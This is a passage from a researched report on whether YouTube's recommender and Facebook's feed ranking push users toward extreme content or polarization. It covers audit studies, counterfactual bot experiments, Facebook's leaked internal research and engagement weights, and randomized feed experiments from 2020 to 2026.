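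The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the idea famous in March 2018 with a New York Times article headlined "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer". She had watched right-wing videos, then opened a new account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders. YouTube soon suggested left-wing conspiracy theories, including some about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, as Maclean's recounted. Tufekci concluded that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

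In her explanation, this could happen without anyone at YouTube intending it, because software trained to keep people watching had apparently learned that they are drawn to something more extreme than what they started with. Chaslot suggested that conspiracy theories in particular would do well because viewers who come to believe that everyone else is lying will spend all their time on YouTube. In her Scientific American article *YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Has a Dark Side*, Tufekci (2019) called for regulation, self-regulation and education, and suggested switching recommendations off on school laptops.

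Tufekci tested YouTube's recommendations by watching for a few hours, without counting how many suggestions were more extreme than the video before. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the test unscientific but noted that The Wall Street Journal had reached similar conclusions a month earlier with help from a former YouTube engineer. Tufekci's article described a mechanism clearly, but it gave no rate or deadline and was about something she believed was already happening.

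### Proposals inside YouTube and the change of January 2019

Some YouTube and Google employees had raised related concerns. In April 2019 Bloomberg published an investigation based on conversations with more than twenty current and former staff, which the Daily Herald ran in full as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. After YouTube began prioritizing watch time in 2012, it set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in October 2016. Engineers used the term "bad virality" for offensive videos that spread widely but broke no rule.

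The best-documented proposal came from Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016. He suggested a third category, between allowed and deleted, for videos that would stay on YouTube but not be recommended. He reasoned that people with bad intentions quickly learn what the rules forbid and stay just within them. YouTube's head of policy rejected the proposal. Zunger was right about a weakness in the rules, but his argument did not depend on viewers becoming more extreme, since a company can have good reason not to promote videos it has nearly banned even if nobody's opinions change.

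Accounts of other episodes rest on anonymous sources. In February 2018, a video calling survivors of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, "crisis actors" reached YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting the page to vetted news sources, but managers refused. Around the same time, an employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. The result must have depended on how broadly the employee defined "alt-right". A person close to the executives did not recall seeing the analysis.

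Managers sometimes acted on such worries. In October 2017 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, proposed paying video creators based on engagement rather than on the advertisements on their videos. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected the plan, partly because he thought it might worsen filter bubbles.

YouTube disputed that it cared only about engagement. It told MIT Technology Review that its recommender had "changed substantially" since Chaslot worked there and now also used surveys, likes and dislikes to measure how satisfied people were. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that extreme content generally "does not perform well on the platform".

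On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced a policy that was essentially Zunger's third category. It would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake cures or a flat earth. The affected videos, less than 1% of the total, would stay on the site, and YouTube might still recommend them to subscribers of the channels that posted them. Fortune (2019) linked the announcement to a test in which BuzzFeed had just found that YouTube still suggested conspiracy videos and material from hate groups after ordinary news searches.

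That December, in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, YouTube reported a 70% fall in the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. If accurate, this is good evidence that recommendations affected how much people watched. It does not show whether viewers found similar videos by other routes, or whether the videos had changed their views. YouTube added that borderline and harmful videos made up only a fraction of 1% of viewing in the United States, though even half a percent of a billion hours a day would be five million hours.

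### What a test has to measure

To be testable, the claim has to say that the recommender moves an ordinary viewer toward more extreme videos than that viewer would have chosen. In symbols,

effect = E(with recommender) − E(without recommender)

where E is the average extremity of what the same person watches. Radicalization requires a positive effect in people who were not already looking for such material. Even then, watching an extreme video is not the same as believing it.

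Researchers can observe what someone watched with recommendations but have to estimate what he would have watched without them, and that estimate can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that extremist videos rise from 1% to 5% of a man's viewing over a year, mostly through recommendations. If links from friends and his own searches would otherwise have raised the share to 6%, the recommender reduced his extremist viewing, even though the rise makes it look as if YouTube radicalized him.

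### Comment trails

The first large study, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), used comments as evidence of what people had watched. It covered more than 72 million comments on 349 channels. The researchers sorted the channels into four categories: ordinary media; the alt-right, which promotes ideas such as a whites-only state; the "alt-lite", which denies supporting white supremacy but entertains its ideas; and the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ.

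In 2017, about 1.25 million people commented on videos from the two milder groups but never on alt-right videos. A year later, roughly 12% of those the researchers could still follow, more than 60,000 people, had commented on an alt-right video. The figure was about 5% among people who had commented only on media channels. About 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder channels.

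The researchers had good evidence that people moved to more extreme channels, but they could not tell why. They collected more than two million recommendations from May to July 2019, without viewing histories. Of the simulations that started on an alt-lite channel and followed five suggested channels, about 4% reached an alt-right channel. When the simulations followed suggested videos instead, only about 0.05% did.

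Viewers could also find these channels without the recommender. Hosts appeared on one another's shows, so a viewer could follow guests from a popular podcast to a white supremacist's channel in a few steps. Becca Lewis, who mapped this network of guests, held that the algorithm was only part of how such channels found an audience. The political scientist Kevin Munger went further, arguing in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful* that journalists and academics had settled on the algorithm as the explanation too early because it implied an obvious solution. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) also gives weight to what creators supply and what viewers want.

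Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev reached a more reassuring conclusion than Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), they studied recommendations among about 800 political channels and found that the software favoured mainstream and neutral ones. But *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) objects that audits without viewing histories probably understate the problem, because the software has no past viewing to adapt to. Records of real users have the opposite weakness, since they mix the software's influence with everything else that shapes what a person watches.

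### What 1,181 Americans watched in 2020

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded both what people watched and what YouTube suggested to them. 1,181 Americans let a browser extension log their visits between July and December 2020. The researchers used expert lists to identify 290 "extremist" channels, such as former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's, and 322 "alternative" channels, the most prominent of which was Joe Rogan's.

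Only 6% of participants watched an extremist channel, and 15% watched an alternative one. Just 0.6% of participants did 80% of the viewing of extremist channels, measured by time. Viewers who already subscribed to at least one such channel accounted for 85% of the views, and about half of all views came from links outside YouTube.

To count "rabbit holes", Chen and colleagues applied four conditions, each on top of the ones before:

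| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One percent of participants made visits that met all four conditions and ended on an extremist channel. Researchers at New York University, using a different definition, asked about 530 people to follow recommendations during a 2020 survey and found that about 3% received steadily narrower and more extreme suggestions. Megan Brown, one of the researchers, called these people outliers but told The Markup that 3% of YouTube's audience is a very large number.

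These figures are strong evidence that YouTube was not leading typical viewers to the extremes in 2020, but weaker evidence about how its extremist audience had formed. Someone who found a white nationalist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and then subscribed would count in 2020 as a person who sought it out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible people may have been radicalized before 2019. The same problem affects their finding that hostility toward women predicted who watched these channels. They measured hostility in a 2018 survey, so viewing in 2020 cannot have caused it, but viewing in 2016 could have.

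Recommendations could also reinforce what a person already believed. *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, by Bisbee, Brown and colleagues, found that among 361 users in autumn 2020, YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to those who already doubted the result. This concern differs from Tufekci's because these users were already sceptical.

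### Bots that copy a viewer, then let the software choose

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the effect of viewers' choices from the effect of the recommender. They used the viewing records of 125 Americans, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right material. For each person, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from that person's record, so the recommender had the same history for each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one always played the top suggestion, one picked at random from the list beside the video, and one picked at random from the home page.

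On average, the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people with centrist tastes and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. When a bot with far-right tastes switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though a few remained on the home page after 90.

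This was the most careful test of the causal question, and it found the opposite of what Tufekci had predicted. But it did not compare YouTube with a site that had no recommender. The bots copied the records of people who had used YouTube for years, so what the researchers call a person's preference may include tastes that earlier recommendations had helped to form. Sandvig had made the same objection to Facebook's study of news exposure. Google's own engineers hoped to change what people watched. Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, reported that Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, said of a new YouTube algorithm in 2019, "We can really lead the users towards a different state." The algorithm was meant to broaden viewers' tastes, though, which would not necessarily make those tastes more extreme.

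A newer French study seems at first to support Tufekci. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) sent bots with no viewing history to YouTube's French news section before the 2022 presidential election. In more than 12,000 sessions, each bot picked a news video at random and let four more play automatically. Among videos by politicians, they counted 444,116 recommendations for the far left, 150,927 for the far right, and fewer than 1,500 for the moderate left, centre and moderate right combined.

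The totals are puzzling because the paper elsewhere gives only about 300,000 recommendations for all YouTube-native creators, the category that includes these politicians. The imbalance is so large that it would probably remain if the totals were corrected. But it appeared with the first video and barely grew over the next four, so the bots did not move toward steadily more extreme material. Figeac and colleagues also say they cannot tell from their design whether YouTube favoured these politicians or the politicians simply posted more. The study's "far left" includes Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a leading presidential candidate, whose videos are hardly comparable to those of an American white supremacist.

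### Testing a recommender that no longer exists

Almost all this evidence describes YouTube after the January 2019 change. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected their recommendations four to six months after it, Chen and colleagues tracked viewers in 2020, and the French bots ran in 2022. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023, so their results apply only to the later period. They write that testing the older system would require recreating it, which they believe is impossible.

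A weak effect in 2020 therefore does not show that Tufekci was wrong in 2018, because YouTube may have fixed the problem by then, perhaps because of her criticism. The change does not show that she was right either, since a company may respond to bad publicity whether or not the accusation is true.

Some evidence from before the 2019 change does count against Tufekci's claim. Hosseinmardi and several of the same colleagues had earlier examined Americans' browsing records from 2016 to 2019. On average, people did not watch more radical content over time or as a session grew longer, and what they watched matched what they read on other sites. If YouTube had been pulling typical viewers steadily toward the extremes, these records should have shown it. But the records did not include what YouTube recommended, and an average can hide a small group whose viewing changed a lot. Most of the tests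 also measured political extremity, but Chaslot and Tufekci had warned about vaccine and flat-earth videos too, which were among the main targets of the 2019 change.

YouTube could probably settle the question if it has kept its records from 2015 to 2018. Researchers would need to know what the software recommended to a large random sample of people, what those people clicked, and what they later searched for or subscribed to. They would also need a comparison group. YouTube introduced the 2019 change gradually, starting with a small set of videos in the United States. If it left a random group of users on the old system for some months, it may already have data from an experiment that outsiders cannot run.

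The groups would have to be large. Suppose 1% of people who had never watched an extremist channel would start seeking one out within six months under the new system, and 1.2% under the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 43,000 people in each group, far more than the 1,181 Chen and colleagues tracked. Among 100 million viewers, the same difference would be 200,000 people.

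## What Facebook's own researchers reported, 2016 to 2021

Facebook's employees could look up what their software had shown to whom and test changes to it on some users, while outsiders studying YouTube had to infer what its recommender did from lists of suggested videos and data from volunteers' browsers. The public learned of some of the employees' findings in May 2020, when The Wall Street Journal published *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), which described internal presentations.

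Far more of Facebook's internal research became public in autumn 2021. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on the company's Civic Integrity team, had left that May with a collection of it. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, who later published many of the documents, report in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* that there were more than 1,300. Haugen chose what to copy, so the collection is good evidence of what particular employees found, but not of how often Facebook's research was reassuring.

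### Extremist groups and the test accounts

In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large political groups in Germany. Most of these groups were private or secret, so people outside the company could hardly have found this out. By her account, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's own tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover", and she concluded in the presentation that "our recommendation systems grow the problem."

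As on YouTube, some of these people would have joined without the recommender, through a search or a friend. If that was true of half of them, the tools caused 32 of every 100 joins. It would also help to know what share of people who joined choirs and gardening clubs did so through the same tools. If that share was also about 64%, the tools were helping groups of every kind grow, not extremist groups in particular. Neither point is much of a reason to keep recommending extremist groups, since even 32% of their joins is a lot.

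Facebook slowly tightened its rules for recommending groups. In February 2020 Zuckerberg said the company tried not to recommend groups that were polarizing or broke its rules. Around the American election that November, it stopped recommending civic and political groups. It later made this change permanent, according to *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an October 2021 memo to Facebook staff.

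Facebook researchers also tested the recommenders with invented users. In 2019 they created "Carol Smith", a conservative American who followed a few pages, including those of Fox News and Donald Trump, and then engaged only with what Facebook recommended. The suggested pages became polarizing within a day and included conspiracy theories within two, VICE reported. In less than a week, Facebook recommended material on QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Trump battles a secret ring of child abusers. A liberal counterpart, "Karen Jones", soon saw jokes about "Moscow Mitch", a nickname for the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, according to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*. The feed of a third account, in India, filled with violent images from the border conflict with Pakistan.

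Each test used a single account that accepted whatever the software offered, so the tests, like Chaslot's audits of YouTube, could not show how many real people would do the same. The results for the two American accounts also differed greatly in seriousness, since one was shown QAnon and the other a rude nickname for a senator. Facebook told CBS News that Carol's case had helped inform its later decision to remove QAnon.

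### The change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed ranking. Zuckerberg said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends and family. The feed would now favour posts likely to produce "meaningful social interactions", and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in the company's internal documents. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Employees feared that users would eventually leave, although they never worked out why the numbers had dropped.

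In a May 2018 presentation, one employee argued that ranking itself discouraged personal posts. The employee reasoned that accepting a friend request has almost no downside when good ranking rarely shows a dull acquaintance's posts, so people collect friends they barely know and then share less about themselves. Other employees disagreed in the comments. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin made the presentation public in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

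The team had little more than a month to choose weights for the new formula, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. It also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments to estimate which kind of response led people to post more. The points for the first half of 2018 were:

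| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, including "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the total according to how close the people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. CBS News, citing another document, gives slightly different figures of 15 points for a comment and 30 for one with a photo, video or link. In both versions, one comment counted for at least as much as 15 likes.

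A wedding photograph with 60 likes and one long comment would score 90 points. A post about a parking dispute with 10 likes, 10 angry faces and six long comments would score 240. If the people arguing were strangers, the multiplier would cut the 240 to 72, putting the post below the photograph. The discount for strangers was therefore a safeguard, but it did nothing about quarrels among friends, and presumably little when someone reshared a stranger's provocative post and friends responded. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material made angry voices more prominent, because false, toxic and violent posts were unusually common among reshares.

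The formula also counted objections as interest. In December 2019 a researcher wrote that people who commented to complain about a post did not realize that doing so would make the software show them more posts like it.

The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz describes a 2019 note in which employees listed more time spent viewing the News Feed as a gain. Both could be true, since the feed is only part of Facebook. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

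### Complaints from publishers and parties

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the new formula rewarded divisive material. BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts about animals and self-care did poorly. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

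BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, because its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. But in November 2018 a Facebook researcher checked its claim and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The 2018 formula may not have caused this pattern, since a provocative story would probably attract both clicks and angry comments in a chronological feed too. Either way, the finding shows that publishers could profit from provoking people, and the researcher warned that some would.

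Political parties told Facebook that they were already posting more negative content. In April 2019 two of its researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team blamed the new formula for a shift in its posts from half negative to 80% negative, by the team's own estimate. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had even changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

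Parties may prefer to blame software for their own conduct, and no one seems to have checked the Polish figure against the posts. Still, the parties were admitting something unflattering, and their accounts agreed across several countries. Outside evidence on which parties gained is tentative. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) reports that the change may have doubled the shares of local Republican parties' posts relative to Democratic ones by early 2019. Republican leaders had complained to Facebook in June 2018 that the new formula was hurting them.

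### Zuckerberg on the prohibited line

In a public note on how Facebook governs content, Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that wherever the company draws the line for what it allows, as a post approaches that line "people will engage with it more on average". Szymielewicz and Głowacka (2023), in *Fixing Recommender Systems*, quote the passage as proof that executives understood what engagement ranking rewards.

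If Zuckerberg was right, stricter rules alone would not help, because the most engaging posts would be the ones just inside the new line. He proposed showing borderline posts to fewer people. If 10% of viewers respond to an ordinary post and 15% to a borderline one, halving the borderline post's score ranks it as if only 7.5% would respond, and its author would have done better to write something milder. Zuckerberg's proposal was close to what Zunger had proposed at YouTube, which announced a similar policy two months later.

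The remedy depends on software that can recognize a borderline post, but Facebook's systems had trouble even with posts that clearly broke the rules. In August 2019, employees estimated that the company acted on only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*.

From November 2018, outsiders, including legislators, could learn from the note, without leaked documents, that Facebook's own research connected engagement with provocative content. But in September 2018, managers had told the News Feed team that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". People who wanted to see hostile posts about groups they disliked could keep seeing them, as long as the posts broke no specific rule.

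### What happened to the proposed fixes

In January 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommender, joined Facebook to lead the integrity team for the News Feed. He soon pushed to reduce the influence of the most active users. Someone who reacted to 1,500 posts had far more effect on the ranking than someone who reacted to 15. These heavy users were much more partisan than average, and some accounts were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Uribe's team proposed "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of posts that heavy users especially favoured. Data scientists also expected it to help against spam and organized manipulation.

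Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, objected. According to people who heard him, he asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared a lot to sell its cookies. Kaplan told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. The worry was reasonable, although Facebook could have checked how many heavy users fit either description. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting, approved the change with its weight cut by 80%, and asked staff not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left within the year. Horwitz and Seetharaman give no measurements of how the full or weakened version affected spam or engagement.

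Facebook's researchers tested a later fix more directly. The 2018 formula included a term called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. For example, suppose the software predicts 3 points of interaction from you on a friend's news and 1 point on a political rumour, plus 4 points from people who would see the rumour after you shared it. With the downstream term, the rumour scores 5 and your friend's news scores 3, so you see the rumour because of what other people may do with it, even though it interests you less.

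Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health information also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg about extending it. She told colleagues that he was open to testing but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Hagey and Horwitz report no figure for the benefit or the expected loss in MSI. The condition was hard to meet because MSI counted the comments and reshares that the change was meant to reduce. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

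In November 2019 a researcher reported that shares and the "angry" and "haha" reactions were much more frequent on civic and health misinformation. Facebook reduced the weight of "angry" from 5 points to 1.5 in early 2020 and to zero that autumn. Employees had considered 0.5, and asked the communications department which number would be "more externally defendable". Szymielewicz and Głowacka write that users saw less problematic content after Facebook moved away from its 2018 weights. But in the parking example above, giving "angry" zero points would reduce the score only from 240 to 190, still more than double the photograph's, because most of the points came from comments.

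Facebook abandoned another change entirely. By August 2019 it had asked users which news sources they trusted, but it decided not to use the answers to show less low-quality news because it wanted to avoid accusations of bias against conservatives, according to an employee's post that Cameron and colleagues published. A year later, a researcher on one of the integrity teams complained in a resignation letter that decision makers had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" promising fixes, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*.

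### Facebook's replies

Facebook responded to the Journal's 2020 article the next day. In *Investments to Fight Polarization*, Rosen (2020) accused the newspaper of using a few rejected ideas to suggest that the company did not care, and of ignoring dozens of changes informed by the company's research. Facebook had taken substantial measures, which included reducing clickbait, demoting stories that fact-checkers found false and no longer recommending groups that repeatedly broke its rules. But Rosen also listed the January 2018 change among the steps against divisive news, although Facebook's researchers had reported a year earlier that political parties blamed that change for their turn to negative posts.

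When the Haugen documents appeared, Facebook objected that they were a "curated selection out of millions of documents" (Fortune, 2021). Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, argued that a company that takes research seriously will still reject some proposals because their downsides are worse than the problem. Both points weaken any claim that Facebook usually ignored its researchers. They are less effective against a specific finding such as Lee's 64%, which no other document would change. Facebook could also have published the research it thought gave a fairer picture.

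Facebook's main argument about polarization was that it began too early to be the company's fault. In its October 2021 memo, the company told staff that American polarization had started rising decades before social media, and that it had fallen in several countries where many people used social media. Hostile and false content also spread on WhatsApp, which has no ranking. These points are good evidence against the claim that Facebook was the main cause. But most of the internal findings were about what the ranking rewarded, and a company can worsen a trend it did not start. A former employee who had studied polarization at Facebook made the same objection to BuzzFeed News about an earlier internal memo. How much the ranking changed people's attitudes is a separate question, which outside researchers later tested by experiment.

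The memo also included a denial that Facebook profited from polarization. In one internal test, researchers gave some users a chronological feed. Those users scrolled past more posts, perhaps looking for something interesting, and Facebook earned more from advertising, so defending engagement did not always mean defending short-term revenue.

### The few forecasts among the measurements

Lee's presentation came seven years after Facebook adopted engagement ranking, and the complaints of 2018 and 2019 concerned a formula already in use, so these employees were detecting harm rather than predicting it. Their work is strong evidence of what managers knew from 2016 on, but it cannot show that anyone could have predicted the same harm in 2009.

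On a slide in a 2018 presentation, a Facebook team told senior executives that "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness" and that, "If left unchecked", they would feed users "more and more divisive content". The forecast was conditional, and the team gave a mechanism but no rate or date. It is hard to judge whether the forecast was right, because Facebook did check its algorithms somewhat, through measures such as the reduced weight for anger. Another team, Common Ground, looked for ways to reduce hostility between users. In mid-2018 it predicted that its proposals might lower engagement, and it described some of them as "antigrowth". Facebook later disbanded the team.

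The January 2018 change is a better test of foresight because it has a launch date. Facebook tried three versions on some of its users beforehand, a spokeswoman told Metz, and it correctly warned publishers that they would probably lose traffic. Such trials could hardly have revealed that publishers and parties would turn to outrage, because they had little reason to write differently until the new formula ranked most of their audience's feeds. James Barnes, a former employee, told the Journal that the company had not understood how the change might backfire. Some outside critics came closer, warning in 2018, when Facebook began to give groups more prominence, that polarizing content would flourish, as The Markup later recalled.

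## Experiments on whether feed ranking changes political attitudes

Facebook's internal research largely left open whether ranking changed anyone's political opinions. Two academics had warned in 2014 that it could, and since 2020 other researchers have tested the idea on tens of thousands of people.

### Two forecasts from 2014

Zittrain (2014) argued in The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* that a social network could tilt a close election unnoticed. Zittrain, a Harvard professor, had thought in 2011 that the effects of personalization were light. In his hypothetical, Mark Zuckerberg prefers one candidate, and Facebook, which can infer people's politics from what they like, shows a reminder to vote only to that candidate's probable supporters. The people with most reason to complain never get the reminder and may not know it exists. Zittrain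 called this "digital gerrymandering", meaning that a site distributes information to serve its own ideological agenda.

He took the idea from a real experiment. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) put a message at the top of about 60 million Facebook users' feeds on the day of the November 2010 US congressional elections. It had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the button. Another 611,000 users got the message without the pictures, and 613,000 got no message. According to public voting records, turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who got the message with pictures than among those who got no message. The message without pictures made no difference. The researchers estimated that the message with pictures produced 60,000 votes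 directly and 280,000 more through close friends. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in turnout.

Zittrain recalled that George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The 2010 message produced about one extra vote for every 177 people who saw it. At that rate, a company could have erased Bush's lead by reminding about 95,000 Al Gore supporters to vote, if their friends also favoured Gore. But the experiment showed that a banner could affect whether people voted, not that the order of posts in a feed could change whom they preferred.

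Zittrain opposed a law against digital gerrymandering because he thought it would violate companies' freedom of speech. He wanted companies to volunteer as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of a doctor or lawyer. They would agree not to rank content for ideological ends and would let users see an unpersonalized feed, and the government could offer tax breaks or legal immunities in return. He did not object to software that gave people what they wanted, so his warning was more about the owners' politics than about engagement ranking.

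Zeynep Tufekci, later known for her criticism of YouTube, made a broader forecast that July in *Engineering the Public*. She argued that political campaigns could combine large amounts of personal data with behavioural science and constant experiments to persuade people individually, with messages nobody else would see. She also argued that the companies that owned the data would gain power.

By then an experiment on emotions had made such fears more common. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two co-authors published it on 2 June 2014, the day after Zittrain's article. For a week in January 2012, they had withheld some posts containing positive or negative words from the feeds of 689,003 users. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. The effect was tiny, but the users had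 not knowingly agreed to take part. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have fully respected the principle of informed consent. According to The Conversation's *Can Facebook influence an election result?*, Clay Johnson, whose firm had built Barack Obama's online campaign in 2008, asked whether Zuckerberg could swing an election by promoting posts from the website Upworthy two weeks beforehand.

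Nobody has shown that Facebook ever used party to decide which users to remind to vote. Zittrain had said only that a company could do this, so the lack of evidence does not refute his forecast, and hardly any evidence could. Both forecasts assumed that changing what a feed shows will change people's political behaviour or opinions, and researchers can test that assumption.

### The 2020 election studies

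The largest tests came from academics who worked with Meta during the 2020 presidential election. In one, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy material there. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil material. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

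Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. In one, researchers removed reshared posts from users' feeds. Users clicked on less partisan news and saw more from moderate sources, but their opinions did not detectably change. In the other, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and found no measurable effect on their attitudes. After these results, the Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, with Guess as its guest, suggested that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

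The null results are good evidence that three months of a different feed does not make American adults noticeably less hostile to the other party. They are much weaker evidence about the long run. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year on a 100-point scale of warmth toward the parties. Even if ranking had caused all of that growth in recent years, a chronological feed that only stopped further growth would make a difference of 0.15 points in three months, far too small for such an experiment to detect.

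Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that Facebook's emergency measures had reduced the amount of unreliable news in the ranked feed, so the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually good alternative. This is a serious objection to any general conclusion about untrustworthy news. It does less to explain the null result for polarization, because most users see little such news in any feed.

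### Feeds reordered to reduce hostility

A chronological feed removes all the effects of ranking at once, and those effects may offset each other. In the Meta experiment, Facebook users with a chronological feed saw less uncivil content but more political content. Other researchers have therefore kept the ranked feed and moved particular kinds of posts up or down.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier experiments on Twitter. In the first, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from both the ranked and the chronological feed of 806 users in February 2023 and asked the users about each one. Users felt angry or sad when they read the political tweets in the ranked feed. Of those tweets, 46% expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 38% of the political tweets in the chronological feed. Users felt 0.17 standard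 deviations worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets. They also said they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's.

The ranked feed also contained more tweets from the other side (16% of political tweets, compared with 11%), which is evidence against the filter bubble as an explanation of hostility. But users answered immediately after reading each tweet, so their answers do not show whether the feeling lasted.

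The second experiment, by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), looked for a more durable effect by using a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes down for some users and up for others. Moving them down warmed users' feelings toward the other party by about 2 degrees on the 100-point scale, and moving them up cooled those feelings by about the same amount. The researchers didn't need X's permission because the extension changed the feed on the user's own computer.

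Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit and kept it running for six months, from before the 2024 election until after the inauguration. They analysed 9,386 people, whom they had randomly assigned to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

| Alternative ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
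| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which a party or public figure took an unexpected position |
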